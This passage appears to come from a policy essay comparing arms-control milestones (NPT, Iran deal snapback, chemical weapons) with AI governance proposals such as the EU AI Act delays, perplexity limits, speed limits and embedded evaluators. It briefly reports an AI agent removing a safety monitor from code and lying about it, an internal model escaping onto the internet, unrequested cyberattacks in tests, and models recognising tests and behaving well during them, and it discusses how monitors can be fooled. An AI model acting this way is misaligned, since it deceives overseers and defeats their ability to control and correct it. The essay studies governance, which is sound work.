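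The 2026 conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May, also failed. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, produced four versions of the final document, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). The United States insisted on a passage faulting Iran over its nuclear programme. Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

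Agreement on the text would have changed little. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, describes it as very modest and says it would have reaffirmed the decisions of 1995, 2000 and 2010. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) blames the five nuclear powers for the lack of meaningful new steps on disarmament. After 26 years, governments were struggling to repeat the promises they had made in 2000. Few of those promises specified an amount or a date, so it was hard to show exactly how far behind governments were.

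### The Iran deal's named days

The nuclear deal between Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) was far more precise. Iran could keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, at a purity of up to 3.67 percent, which is enough for power plants but far below weapons grade. In return, the other parties would lift sanctions in stages, on days that the deal named:

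| Named day | When it came | What it released |
|---|---|---|
| Finalisation Day | 14 July 2015, when the talks ended | Nothing yet, though the UN Security Council endorsed the deal six days later |
| Adoption Day | 18 October 2015, 90 days after the endorsement | Iran began its cuts, and the United States and European Union prepared the legal orders to lift sanctions |
| Implementation Day | 16 January 2016, once inspectors had confirmed the cuts | Most nuclear-related UN, European and American sanctions ended |
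| Transition Day | 18 October 2023, eight years after Adoption Day | UN limits on Iran's missile work ended, but European governments kept sanctions they had been due to lift |
| Termination Day | Due on 18 October 2025, ten years after Adoption Day | The Security Council was to close Iran's nuclear file |

The most important of these days had no fixed date. Iran got its main reward only when inspectors reported that it had removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium), shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad and disabled the core of a reactor at Arak. Iran did all this in 90 days. North Korea had much less reason to hurry, because its promised reactors were nine years away.

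President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. According to Wasil and colleagues, his administration objected that the deal restricted Iran's nuclear programme too little and did not cover its missiles or its role in regional conflicts. These objections did not concern a missed milestone, and inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied.

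Iran kept to the limits for another year and then abandoned them in stages. In May 2019 it gave the remaining parties 60 days to make up for the American sanctions. In July it exceeded the limits on the amount and purity of its uranium. By January 2020 it had also dropped the limits on centrifuge research, the use of its underground plant at Fordow and the number of centrifuges. It announced each step ahead of time and said it would reverse them all if sanctions relief returned. This was close to Osgood's method in reverse, with small escalations that invited a response. The relief didn't come, and in April 2021 Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent.

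### The snapback of 2025

The deal's designers had prepared for Iranian cheating with a snapback, the automatic return of lifted sanctions after a breach. Security Council sanctions normally need a vote, which any of the five permanent members, including Russia, can veto. Under the snapback, once a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia couldn't use its veto to block their return.

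The United States tried to use the snapback in 2020, but most Council members replied that it had given up that right when it left the deal. Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in, triggered it on 28 August 2025. By then Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, and Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites in June. The three governments offered to delay if Iran resumed talks with the United States, let inspectors back in and accounted for its uranium, but they didn't think Iran had done enough. Russia and China proposed a six-month extension, but only four of the Council's fifteen members supported it, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time.

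The right to use the snapback would have expired three weeks later, on Termination Day. Britain, France and Germany had tolerated Iran's breaches for years, partly because they hoped to revive the deal, but the approaching expiry forced them to decide whether to use it.

The mechanism worked as designed, but it didn't bring back the limits on uranium. Iran, Russia and China rejected it as legally invalid, so the sanctions returned without the support of two major powers. The mechanism could also punish Iran for breaking the deal, but the deal had no equivalent penalty for the United States when it withdrew. Iran could respond only by breaking the limits itself, which is roughly what it did.

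### What separates the three records

| | Chemical weapons | Non-Proliferation Treaty steps | Iran deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-state | No chemical weapons anywhere | No nuclear weapons, at some unspecified time | Disputed |
| Quantity | Share of declared tonnes | Almost none | Kilograms, purity and centrifuges |
| Date | Four deadlines and a final extension | Very few | Named days, one of them set by inspection |
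| Consequence | Closer supervision | None agreed | Return of UN sanctions, on Iran only |
| Result | Declared stocks destroyed, many years late | Mostly unmet | Iran complied for over three years, then left in stages |

The Iran deal had the harshest consequence but still collapsed, probably because its parties had never agreed on where it was leading. Iran expected to end up with a large, unrestricted civilian enrichment programme. The deal's American critics thought Iran should never have one, so they saw each later date as bringing the danger closer. The parties in the chemical case all wanted the same result, and a mild consequence was enough.

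That comparison is suggestive, but it rests on three cases that differ in other ways too. Governments value nuclear weapons far more than chemical ones, and this alone might explain much of the difference.

A fairer test compares promises by the same governments about the same weapons. Russia and the United States met START's phased ceilings and, in February 2018, New START's limits on time, but made little progress on the undated steps of 2000. Numbers and dates therefore seem to help, although governments usually attach numbers to things they have already decided to do and stay vague about the rest. A government's refusal to name an amount or a date may be the earliest sign that it doesn't intend to act.

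The timetable for destroying chemical weapons probably survived missed deadlines more because it set quantities than because it set dates. When Russia missed its deadlines, everyone could see that it had destroyed 1 percent of its stockpile, then 49, then 60, and could judge whether it was still trying. If the treaty had required only "substantial progress by 2007", the members would have had to argue about whether Russia had missed the deadline.

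### The European Union moves its dates

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, is one of the few AI rules with a full timetable. Bans on a few practices, such as some forms of social scoring, applied from February 2025. Duties for developers of general-purpose models followed that August. The largest set of duties covers "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, with another year for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

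In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review, reported that the change took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the first group and from 2 August 2028 for the products. The same law bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026.

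The EU delayed the duties because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, much as Russia's destruction plants had been. But companies can go on building and selling high-risk AI during the extra 16 months, whereas Russia couldn't improve its chemical weapons while it waited to destroy them. The Act also exempts many systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless they are later substantially redesigned, so a later start probably exempts more systems.

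The EU's dates were also easy to move. Under the original law the duties would have started automatically, so those who wanted a delay had to act, as with the snapback. Supporters of a delay won only four votes in the Security Council, whereas the EU's delay had the support of the Commission, most member governments and a majority of the European Parliament.

### The red lines due by the end of 2026

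In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for, and to enforce the agreement robustly. Their examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and letting it copy itself without human approval.

By late November 2026 the United States and China, whose participation matters most, were far from a binding red-line agreement with enforcement. Their dialogue and incident channel prohibit nothing, and their understanding on military AI, which comes closer to a red line, is still unwritten. To reach an agreement by 31 December, they would have to negotiate it from scratch within weeks.

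The Call has a date and a fairly clear end-state, but it sets no numerical target. It leaves the exact prohibitions to governments, which is reasonable for a petition. More importantly, the governments that would have to meet the deadline neither chose it nor promised to meet it, so none will be in breach on 1 January 2027. Campaigners can still point out that the date has passed and ask governments to set their own.

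### Calendars against fast growth

AI changes so quickly that a deadline chosen for one generation of systems may apply to a very different one. Chemical weapons, by contrast, were about as dangerous at the end of the timetable for destroying them as at the beginning.

A common measure of AI ability is the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself*, says that this length has been doubling roughly every four months. If it doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it will have grown by

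growth = 2^(*t*/*d*)

With a doubling time of four months, that is 2³, or eightfold, in one year and 2⁹, or 512-fold, in three. The nonprofit METR, which developed the measure, found a slower doubling time of about seven months for the whole period from 2019 to 2025, in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The difference matters more the further away the deadline is:

| Time until the deadline | Growth if length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
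|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 16 months (the EU's first postponement) | 16-fold | 4.9-fold |
| 3 years (the first chemical weapons deadline) | 512-fold | 35-fold |
| 5 years (the usual gap between nuclear reviews) | 32,768-fold | 380-fold |

Suppose an AI system can complete tasks that take a person 16 hours. At the faster rate, its successors would manage tasks of 128 hours, or about three working weeks, after one year, and about 8,200 hours, or four working years, after three. The five-year figure is too large to take seriously as a forecast, because something would probably slow the trend before then. METR also warns that its present tests are unreliable above 16 hours, so even the one-year figure would be hard to confirm. Nor does danger rise in proportion to task length. Planners would still face a difficulty, because even at the slower rate, a three-year deadline would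 apply to systems that handle tasks 35 times as long as those AI could handle when the deadline was set.

Planners could turn the formula around and ask how far away a deadline can be. If they are willing to let the length of tasks grow by a factor of *k* before the next check, they have

*t* = *d* × log₂ *k*

months. For fourfold growth, that means eight months at the faster rate and 14 at the slower one. If they assume the slower rate and wait 14 months, but the faster one turns out to be right, the growth will be about elevenfold. Eight months is less time than it took to carry the EU's postponement from proposal to law.

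Dates therefore suit some AI milestones much better than others. A government can estimate fairly well how long it will take to register its large data centres, hire inspectors or file a baseline declaration, and none of these gets much harder as models improve. It can't estimate when researchers will know how to control a more capable system, so the usual alternative for that kind of milestone is a gate. Governments can also bring dates forward when they learn more, as they did under the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals.

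Where planners do set a date for an AI milestone, they should decide beforehand what happens if the work isn't ready. The chemical weapons rules suggest keeping the danger from growing during the delay. Suppose two governments promise to have inspectors in every large data centre by 1 June. They could agree that if either is late, no company in either country may start a training run larger than the biggest one already completed until the inspectors are in place. Both governments and their companies would then have a reason to finish. A government that was behind in the AI race might welcome the freeze and be late on purpose, so the agreement would also need a way to check whether each government was trying, such as monthly counts of the data centres that inspectors had reached.

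## Milestones set by capability or proof of safety

A gate makes further work depend on a result instead of a date. A complete gate has five parts: a measurement of the system, a threshold set in advance, a specified safeguard the developer must put in place if the system crosses the threshold, a judge who decides whether the safeguard is good enough, and a rule for what must stop until then. Suppose testers find that a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The company must then add filters that block such requests and security to prevent theft of the model. Until a regulator approves both, the company may study the model but not release it.

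Drafters also have to decide what happens when the evidence is too weak to show whether a model is dangerous or safe. A pure capability gate lets work continue, because it stops work only if a test shows that the model is dangerous. A gate that requires proof of safety stops work, because the developer hasn't shown that the model is safe.

### The if-then commitments of 2023 and 2024

AI companies began to make the development and deployment of models conditional on safety measures in 2023. That September, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into safety levels based on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The company promised to pause training if a model was about to reach a level before the matching safeguards were ready. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework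 in May 2024. The same month, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them.

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes this approach, in which a developer commits to taking certain precautions if its model gains a certain dangerous ability. People who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive can still sign the same commitment, because most of the burden comes only if the ability appears.

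A company has to test its models often enough to notice when one is approaching a threshold. In 2023 Anthropic planned to test whenever effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold. It aimed to set its warning level at one-sixth of the level it considered dangerous. A model just under the warning level at one test could therefore reach at most two-thirds of the dangerous level by the next.

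### How the gates held

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third safety level to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons, including biological ones. It treated the inconclusive test as a reason for caution, but could still release the model after adding filters and tightening security.

Stopping development costs a company much more. In a new version of its policy, effective 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Amodei estimates that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so this exception could cover most situations in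 which a pause would matter.

A reasonable argument for the change is that if the most careful company stops alone, the others will keep going and a less careful one may take the lead. But competitors would need some assurance before slowing down themselves, and a promise that a company may drop under competitive pressure gives them little. The episode suggests that companies will keep a voluntary gate that requires safeguards before a release, but are much less likely to keep one that could make them fall behind competitors.

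OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set two capability thresholds. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI had to have safeguards ready before deploying it. A model at the Critical level could create new routes to severe harm, so it also needed safeguards during development. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

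On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing Astra to selected customers two days later. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and OpenAI planned to limit the full abilities to a small group of testers.

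So the threshold changed what OpenAI did, although less than four weeks passed between the warning and the release. OpenAI itself did the measuring, built the safeguards and judged them sufficient. Later that month the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported on a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's filters switched off. In 29.2 percent of simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The result shows how much Astra's safety depends on the filters, which are switched on in the version customers get.

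The safeguards during development were less convincing. They failed to keep an internal model off the internet in September, and in October OpenAI disclosed that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

### Pachocki's common limits

Three days after Astra's release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already warned in an essay called *An Alien Mind* that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* noted that OpenAI announced the same day that its researchers were getting 3.1 days of machine work for each day of their own.

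In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Pachocki, who wanted to slow AI progress, suggested that developers agree on limits none of them would cross until researchers had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. Developers would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

To calculate perplexity, testers give a model a text it has not trained on. At each token, they record the probability *p* that the model had given to the token that actually came next. For a text of *N* tokens,

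loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *N*, where *n* = *N*

perplexity = *e*^loss

If a model gives every correct token a probability of one-half, its loss is about 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. A perfect model would give every correct token a probability of 1. Its loss would be 0 and its perplexity 1, the lowest possible value, as ZeroEntropy's *Perplexity* explains.

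News reports nevertheless gave OpenAI's models scores such as 0.76. Those figures are the loss, also called log-perplexity. OpenAI measured it on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it had kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The perplexities below assume natural logarithms, the usual choice for training loss:

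| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 2 | About 50% | Unknown |

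Pachocki argues for using perplexity because, in his view, training a model to predict text creates most of its intelligence, while later methods mostly draw it out. A perplexity limit would also avoid the main weakness of a compute cap, which allows more capable models as training methods improve. If a company trains a better predictor with the same chips, the model's perplexity falls and moves closer to the limit. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, made a similar argument for perplexity over compute.

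But perplexity misses whatever developers add after this first stage of training, called pretraining. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later training and from models that reason at length before answering. If governments had set a limit just below GPT-4's score in 2023, it would have allowed all of that progress. Pachocki accepts that reasoning adds ability without lowering perplexity, and he wants other measurements alongside it. Judging by this record, a limit on capability would have to rely heavily on those other measurements.

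It's also unclear where the first limit should go. Pachocki expects transformative new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of the race to superintelligence, replied that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. That uncertainty is a good reason to set a limit somewhere, but it doesn't help negotiators much in choosing between 0.75 and 0.70.

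### How a company could get under the limit

Companies have usually wanted low perplexity because it shows that training is working. Under Pachocki's limits, a company that wanted to continue would have a reason to make its score look worse, which is much easier than making it look better.

A company could raise a model's average loss per token by dividing text into longer tokens. Suppose the model's losses on a file add up to 270. If the company splits the file into 360 tokens, the average is 0.75, but if it splits the file into 300 longer tokens, the average is 0.90. That gap is as wide as the one between GPT-4 and the model that solved open problems in mathematics. Lambert's *Perplexity of a probability distribution* warns against comparing models with different vocabularies for this reason.

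Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would remove most of this problem. A company could still raise its model's loss during the test by cutting every probability by a tenth and spreading the removed probability over the whole vocabulary. This would add about 0.1 to the loss, so a model at 0.70 would score about 0.80 even though it was just as capable.

A score obtained honestly can also mislead. Perplexity depends on how confident a model is as well as how often it is right, so *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) finds that it doesn't always favour the more accurate model. For example, a model choosing between two options that is right 80 percent of the time and always 80 percent confident has a loss of 0.50. A model that is right 85 percent of the time but always 99 percent confident has a loss of 0.70, because its mistakes are penalized heavily. A rule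 that stopped models with a loss below 0.60 would stop the first model and allow the second, more accurate one.

Outside evaluators could prevent most of the deliberate cheating by running each model themselves on a secret text. They would need access to the base model, which companies guard closely. Until they have that access, thezvi suggests that each company publish scores for its own models, which would at least show how quickly it is advancing. OpenAI has done this, with the drawback that competitors can now see its progress.

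### What would count as a better monitor

The safeguard in Pachocki's proposal is as important as the threshold. His example of a safeguard is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes before it acts for signs of misbehaviour. Current monitors work only while that reasoning reflects what the model is doing. Pachocki expects present methods of checking a model's alignment to get worse, partly because models are becoming more aware of when someone is testing them.

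To make this a milestone, the developers would have to agree on how good the new monitor must be. They could ask outside testers to plant attempts at sabotage and count how many the monitor misses. If it catches all of them in *n* independent trials, the testers can be 95 percent confident that its true miss rate is below roughly

3 ÷ *n*

A perfect record in 300 trials would therefore support a claim that it misses fewer than 1 percent of such attempts. To support a claim of fewer than one in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 trials. The calculation also assumes that real sabotage looks like the planted kind. If a model can recognise a test and behave well during it, even a perfect record over many trials is weak evidence of safety.

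Pachocki didn't say what the first limit should be or when it might take effect (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). He also didn't settle who would verify the milestone (International Business Times, 2026, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*). Despite these large gaps, Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed perplexity as a natural measure for such limits.

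### Altman and Brockman's limits relative to people

Eight days later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. They argued that even a perfectly aligned AI could escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They would let the limits rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

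They also want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They would base the thresholds on perplexity, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ", and on other evaluations. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor its models.

Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is a poor guide to how AI compares with people. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even fairly small language models predicted the next token better than people did. AI passed humans on this measure years ago, when it was plainly less capable at most other things. A capability limit defined relative to people would need a different measure, perhaps how well human experts can follow and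 correct a model's work.

Altman and Brockman don't specify a numerical limit, who would judge it, or a penalty, and they leave "society" to decide how far AI should exceed people. Altman called it a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduced. He has also suggested that discussing perplexity could help the White House Accord of September 2026, in which six companies promised to develop safety standards. But the accord is not legally enforceable, as Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* noted, so a company that refused a perplexity limit under it would face little more than criticism.

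### Amodei's speed limit

On the same day, 30 November, Amodei published five principles for American legislation. He wants companies to assess their models' risks, submit to testing and audits, and host embedded evaluators. He also wants speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and broader measures to control the pace of frontier AI development.

The speed limit is the most specific. After training a new frontier model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build a more capable one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If the agency did so whenever a model failed its tests, the company would have to wait until the model passed, rather than only for a fixed period.

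Anthropic has meanwhile adopted a wait of 14 days, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported, and may lengthen it. Work on safety is exempt. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. A rough calculation shows what he means. Suppose a company needs 120 days to build each new model and can't start until the last one is free to help, and suppose AI later cuts those 120 days to 10:

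| Waiting period | New models a year, at 120 days each | New models a year, at 10 days each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 37 |
| 14 days | 2.7 | 15 |
| 60 days | 2.0 | 5 |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 4 |

Anthropic's 14-day wait would make little difference at the slower pace. At the faster pace, it would still allow 15 generations in a year, whereas a 90-day wait would keep the company close to its current pace. Either wait would have a smaller effect in practice, because people and older models could keep working during it. The rule limits how often a new model can join the work, but not how much better each one may be.

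The definitions would matter. If the clock starts when training ends, a company could use a nearly finished model for research and complete its training later. It could also release many small improvements and claim that none advances the frontier. The exemption for safety work could also be disputed, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful for building the next one.

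Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety and which as capability. It is equally sceptical of Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, because outsiders never saw the original date and Anthropic alone will decide when its preparations are good enough. The newsletter accepts that Anthropic changed its schedule, since the company had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month and could face legal trouble if that were false.

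The delay seems to have been useful. Amodei says it freed staff who found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Independent evaluators could make the next delay easier to trust by recording the planned start of training and what has to be ready by then. METR, which began assessing Anthropic in October, could confirm both.

In practice, the proposals and existing rules leave very different amounts to the companies:

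| Rule or proposal | Who measures | Who decides | What happens to a company that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Mainly OpenAI | OpenAI | It can rewrite its own rule |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic | Anthropic | It can rewrite its own rule |
| Pachocki's common limits | Unsettled | Unsettled | Nothing, unless companies or governments agree on a penalty |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Unsettled | "Society", by some unstated means | Same as above |
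| Amodei's 60 to 90 days | Companies, with outside auditors and evaluators | Congress sets the wait and an agency can extend it | It would break the law, if Congress passed one |

### Capture of the rules

Critics of these proposals worry about regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the rules or officials that are supposed to restrain them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups.

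Amodei replied that month that Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California safety law that exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main requirements. The exemption partly addresses the charge, but Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, has since argued that it makes things worse. He says that rules that apply only to companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and shut out everyone else.

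Whether he is right depends on which rule Congress adopts. Risk reports and audits have large fixed costs. A compliance team that costs $20 million a year is a minor expense for a company with tens of billions in revenue, but could ruin a new one as it approached the frontier. The waiting period instead slows the leaders and leaves everyone behind them free to catch up. A company trying to protect its lead would be unlikely to ask for it, unless it expected its rivals to lose more.

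Le Pogam also objects that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never addresses how to align the officials who could stop it. An agency with open-ended power to extend a wait could favour one company over another, or give in to a president who did. Congress could reduce this risk by separating the roles. Evaluators would publish their measurements, the agency would decide under written criteria, and a company could challenge the decision in court. This would slow the process, though, and a company might go to court simply to cause delay.

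### Evaluators who depend on the evaluated

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that AI companies should pace themselves at all. Responding to Amodei's first essay, in September, he grants that Amodei probably believes what he writes. But he thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which could revise them once they got in its way.

Karpf's best argument is about the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei models on bank supervisors. Banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf expects AI evaluators to be either paid like Anthropic's staff, with money from the same funders, or paid far less and eager for a job there. He thinks they would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

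Amodei's November essay answers part of this objection. He now wants a law, and writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He also wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have followed the rules. That leaves the problem of who pays the evaluators. Congress could address it by charging every frontier company a levy and having a public body hire and assign the evaluators, who would have to wait a few years before joining a company they had inspected.

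In a commentary on Amodei's second essay, thezvi reports that companies are giving evaluators some access but not the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. Coe and Vaynman found that governments face the same trade-off between access and secrecy in weapons inspections. Thezvi also worries that a company could satisfy a law with a risk report written for that purpose. He says Anthropic already keeps one framework for California's law and another that it takes more seriously.

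### Competitors outside the scheme

A gate may also fail because a company it was meant to stop never agreed to it. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026. One of its managers had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could be even harder to include.

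Companies have been reluctant to agree on limits without a government, partly because competitors who jointly hold back a product may break antitrust law. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman said in September that OpenAI needn't wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to address safety. A company can share test results or pause its own work without either, but an agreement by several companies to cap their models is legally riskier and would be safer under a statute. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which improves the chances of a law, but President Trump opposes broad limits and could veto it.

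An American law would still not apply in China. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If a company takes 120 days per model and can do nothing useful while it waits, a 60- to 90-day wait for each model would delay it by four to five months a year. A six-month lead would then disappear in 14 to 18 months, and a twelve-month lead in two and a half to three years. These are worst cases, because companies would keep working during the waits.

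Amodei answers, in thezvi's summary, that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China, such as export controls, which he wants to keep. To preserve the lead, the controls would have to delay Chinese developers by about as many months each year as the waits delay American ones. If the controls fell short of that, the United States would have to shorten the wait, accept a shrinking lead or persuade China to adopt a wait too. In September, Amodei argued for a speed limit agreed with rival states, saying that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. But he ranked it among the harder agreements to reach, according to ABC News.

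## Choosing steps when the final goal is disputed

Amodei wants AI development to continue at a controlled pace, while Barnett and Scher want it to halt. Neither side is likely to persuade the other soon, but both want outsiders to be able to check what AI companies are doing. They could support the same inspection law and still disagree about the final goal.

People can agree on a measure without agreeing on the reasons for it. In the 1990s the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorized agreement. For example, two legislators can vote to protect an endangered plant, one because she thinks people have duties to nature and the other because he hopes the plant contains a new medicine. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 came about in much the same way. The philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in the preparatory work, recalled that people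 with opposed beliefs had agreed on the rights as long as nobody asked them why.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement to AI policy. Researchers at the time seemed divided between those who worked on present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who worried about much more capable systems in the future. Stix and Maas recommend such an agreement when the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. One of their examples is a norm of caution about publishing AI research that others could misuse. Some researchers would support it to protect vulnerable people from abuse, and others because they fear the open development of advanced AI.

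They also argue that governments listen more to experts who agree with each other. Scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s agreed closely on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and may have lost influence as a result. These cases are only illustrations, and the superpowers had their own reasons to avoid an expensive race in missile defences.

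An agreement of this kind can break suddenly. Suppose safety campaigners support a chip registry because a halt to AI development would require one, and trade officials support it because it would expose smuggling. The coalition would probably hold while the registry was only used to count chips, but it could split as soon as a government used it to close a data centre, because the trade officials had never agreed to that. Stix and Maas add that a quick agreement can cut short a discussion that might have led both sides to a better policy.

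They are most worried about agreements on vague principles, which hide a disagreement without producing any action. The *Pacing the Frontier* letter of July 2026 had some of this weakness. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, pointed out that "pacing" could cover many different policies. But the letter's signatories and opponents may disagree mainly about how fast AI could advance. The blogger Zvi argued in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that most signatories want AI to advance at least as fast as the opponents do, and want to prevent only a far greater acceleration. If he is right, the two sides could agree on a limit that applies only above a stated speed, since those who think AI will never reach that speed would expect to give up nothing.

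### Testing a step against each end-state

Some steps suit several end-states much better than other steps do. Planners can ask whether a step would help under each plausible end-state, and whether the parties could undo it if they turned out to be wrong. The same questions are useful when everyone shares a goal but doesn't yet know whether it can be achieved.

| Step | Halt | Paced development | Permanent ban | Few limits | Can the parties undo it? |
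|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Essential for finding the chips | Shows who could exceed the agreed pace | Essential for enforcement | Some help against smuggling | Mostly, but rivals keep what they have learned |
| Embedded evaluators | Can confirm that companies have stopped | Central | Can warn when a system nears the banned level | Some help in finding faults and thefts | Yes, though evaluators will remember trade secrets |
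| Waiting period | Gains a little time | Central | Gains a little time | Harmful | Yes, but a company may not regain a lost lead |
| Compute cap | Central | Helps if high enough | Helps until algorithms improve | Harmful | Yes, but progress may then jump |

These ratings are judgements, and the details of each step could change them. The jump in the last row could happen if companies kept buying chips while the cap was in place and then used them all as soon as it was lifted.

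The chip registry best serves people who disagree about the final goal. Even the Trump administration, which opposes broad limits on AI, restricts China's access to chips and would benefit from better records of where they go. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit with a very different goal, has called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its *Early US policy priorities for AGI* lists an international chip registry among the tools that could verify an agreement with China to slow AI development.

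A compute cap fails the test of benefiting everyone because it would harm people who want few limits, but that isn't a good enough reason to reject it. Any real restraint on AI would fail in the same way, so requiring every step to pass would give opponents of all limits a veto. It makes more sense to use the test to decide which steps to take first, and to leave the others until there is more evidence or a stronger majority.

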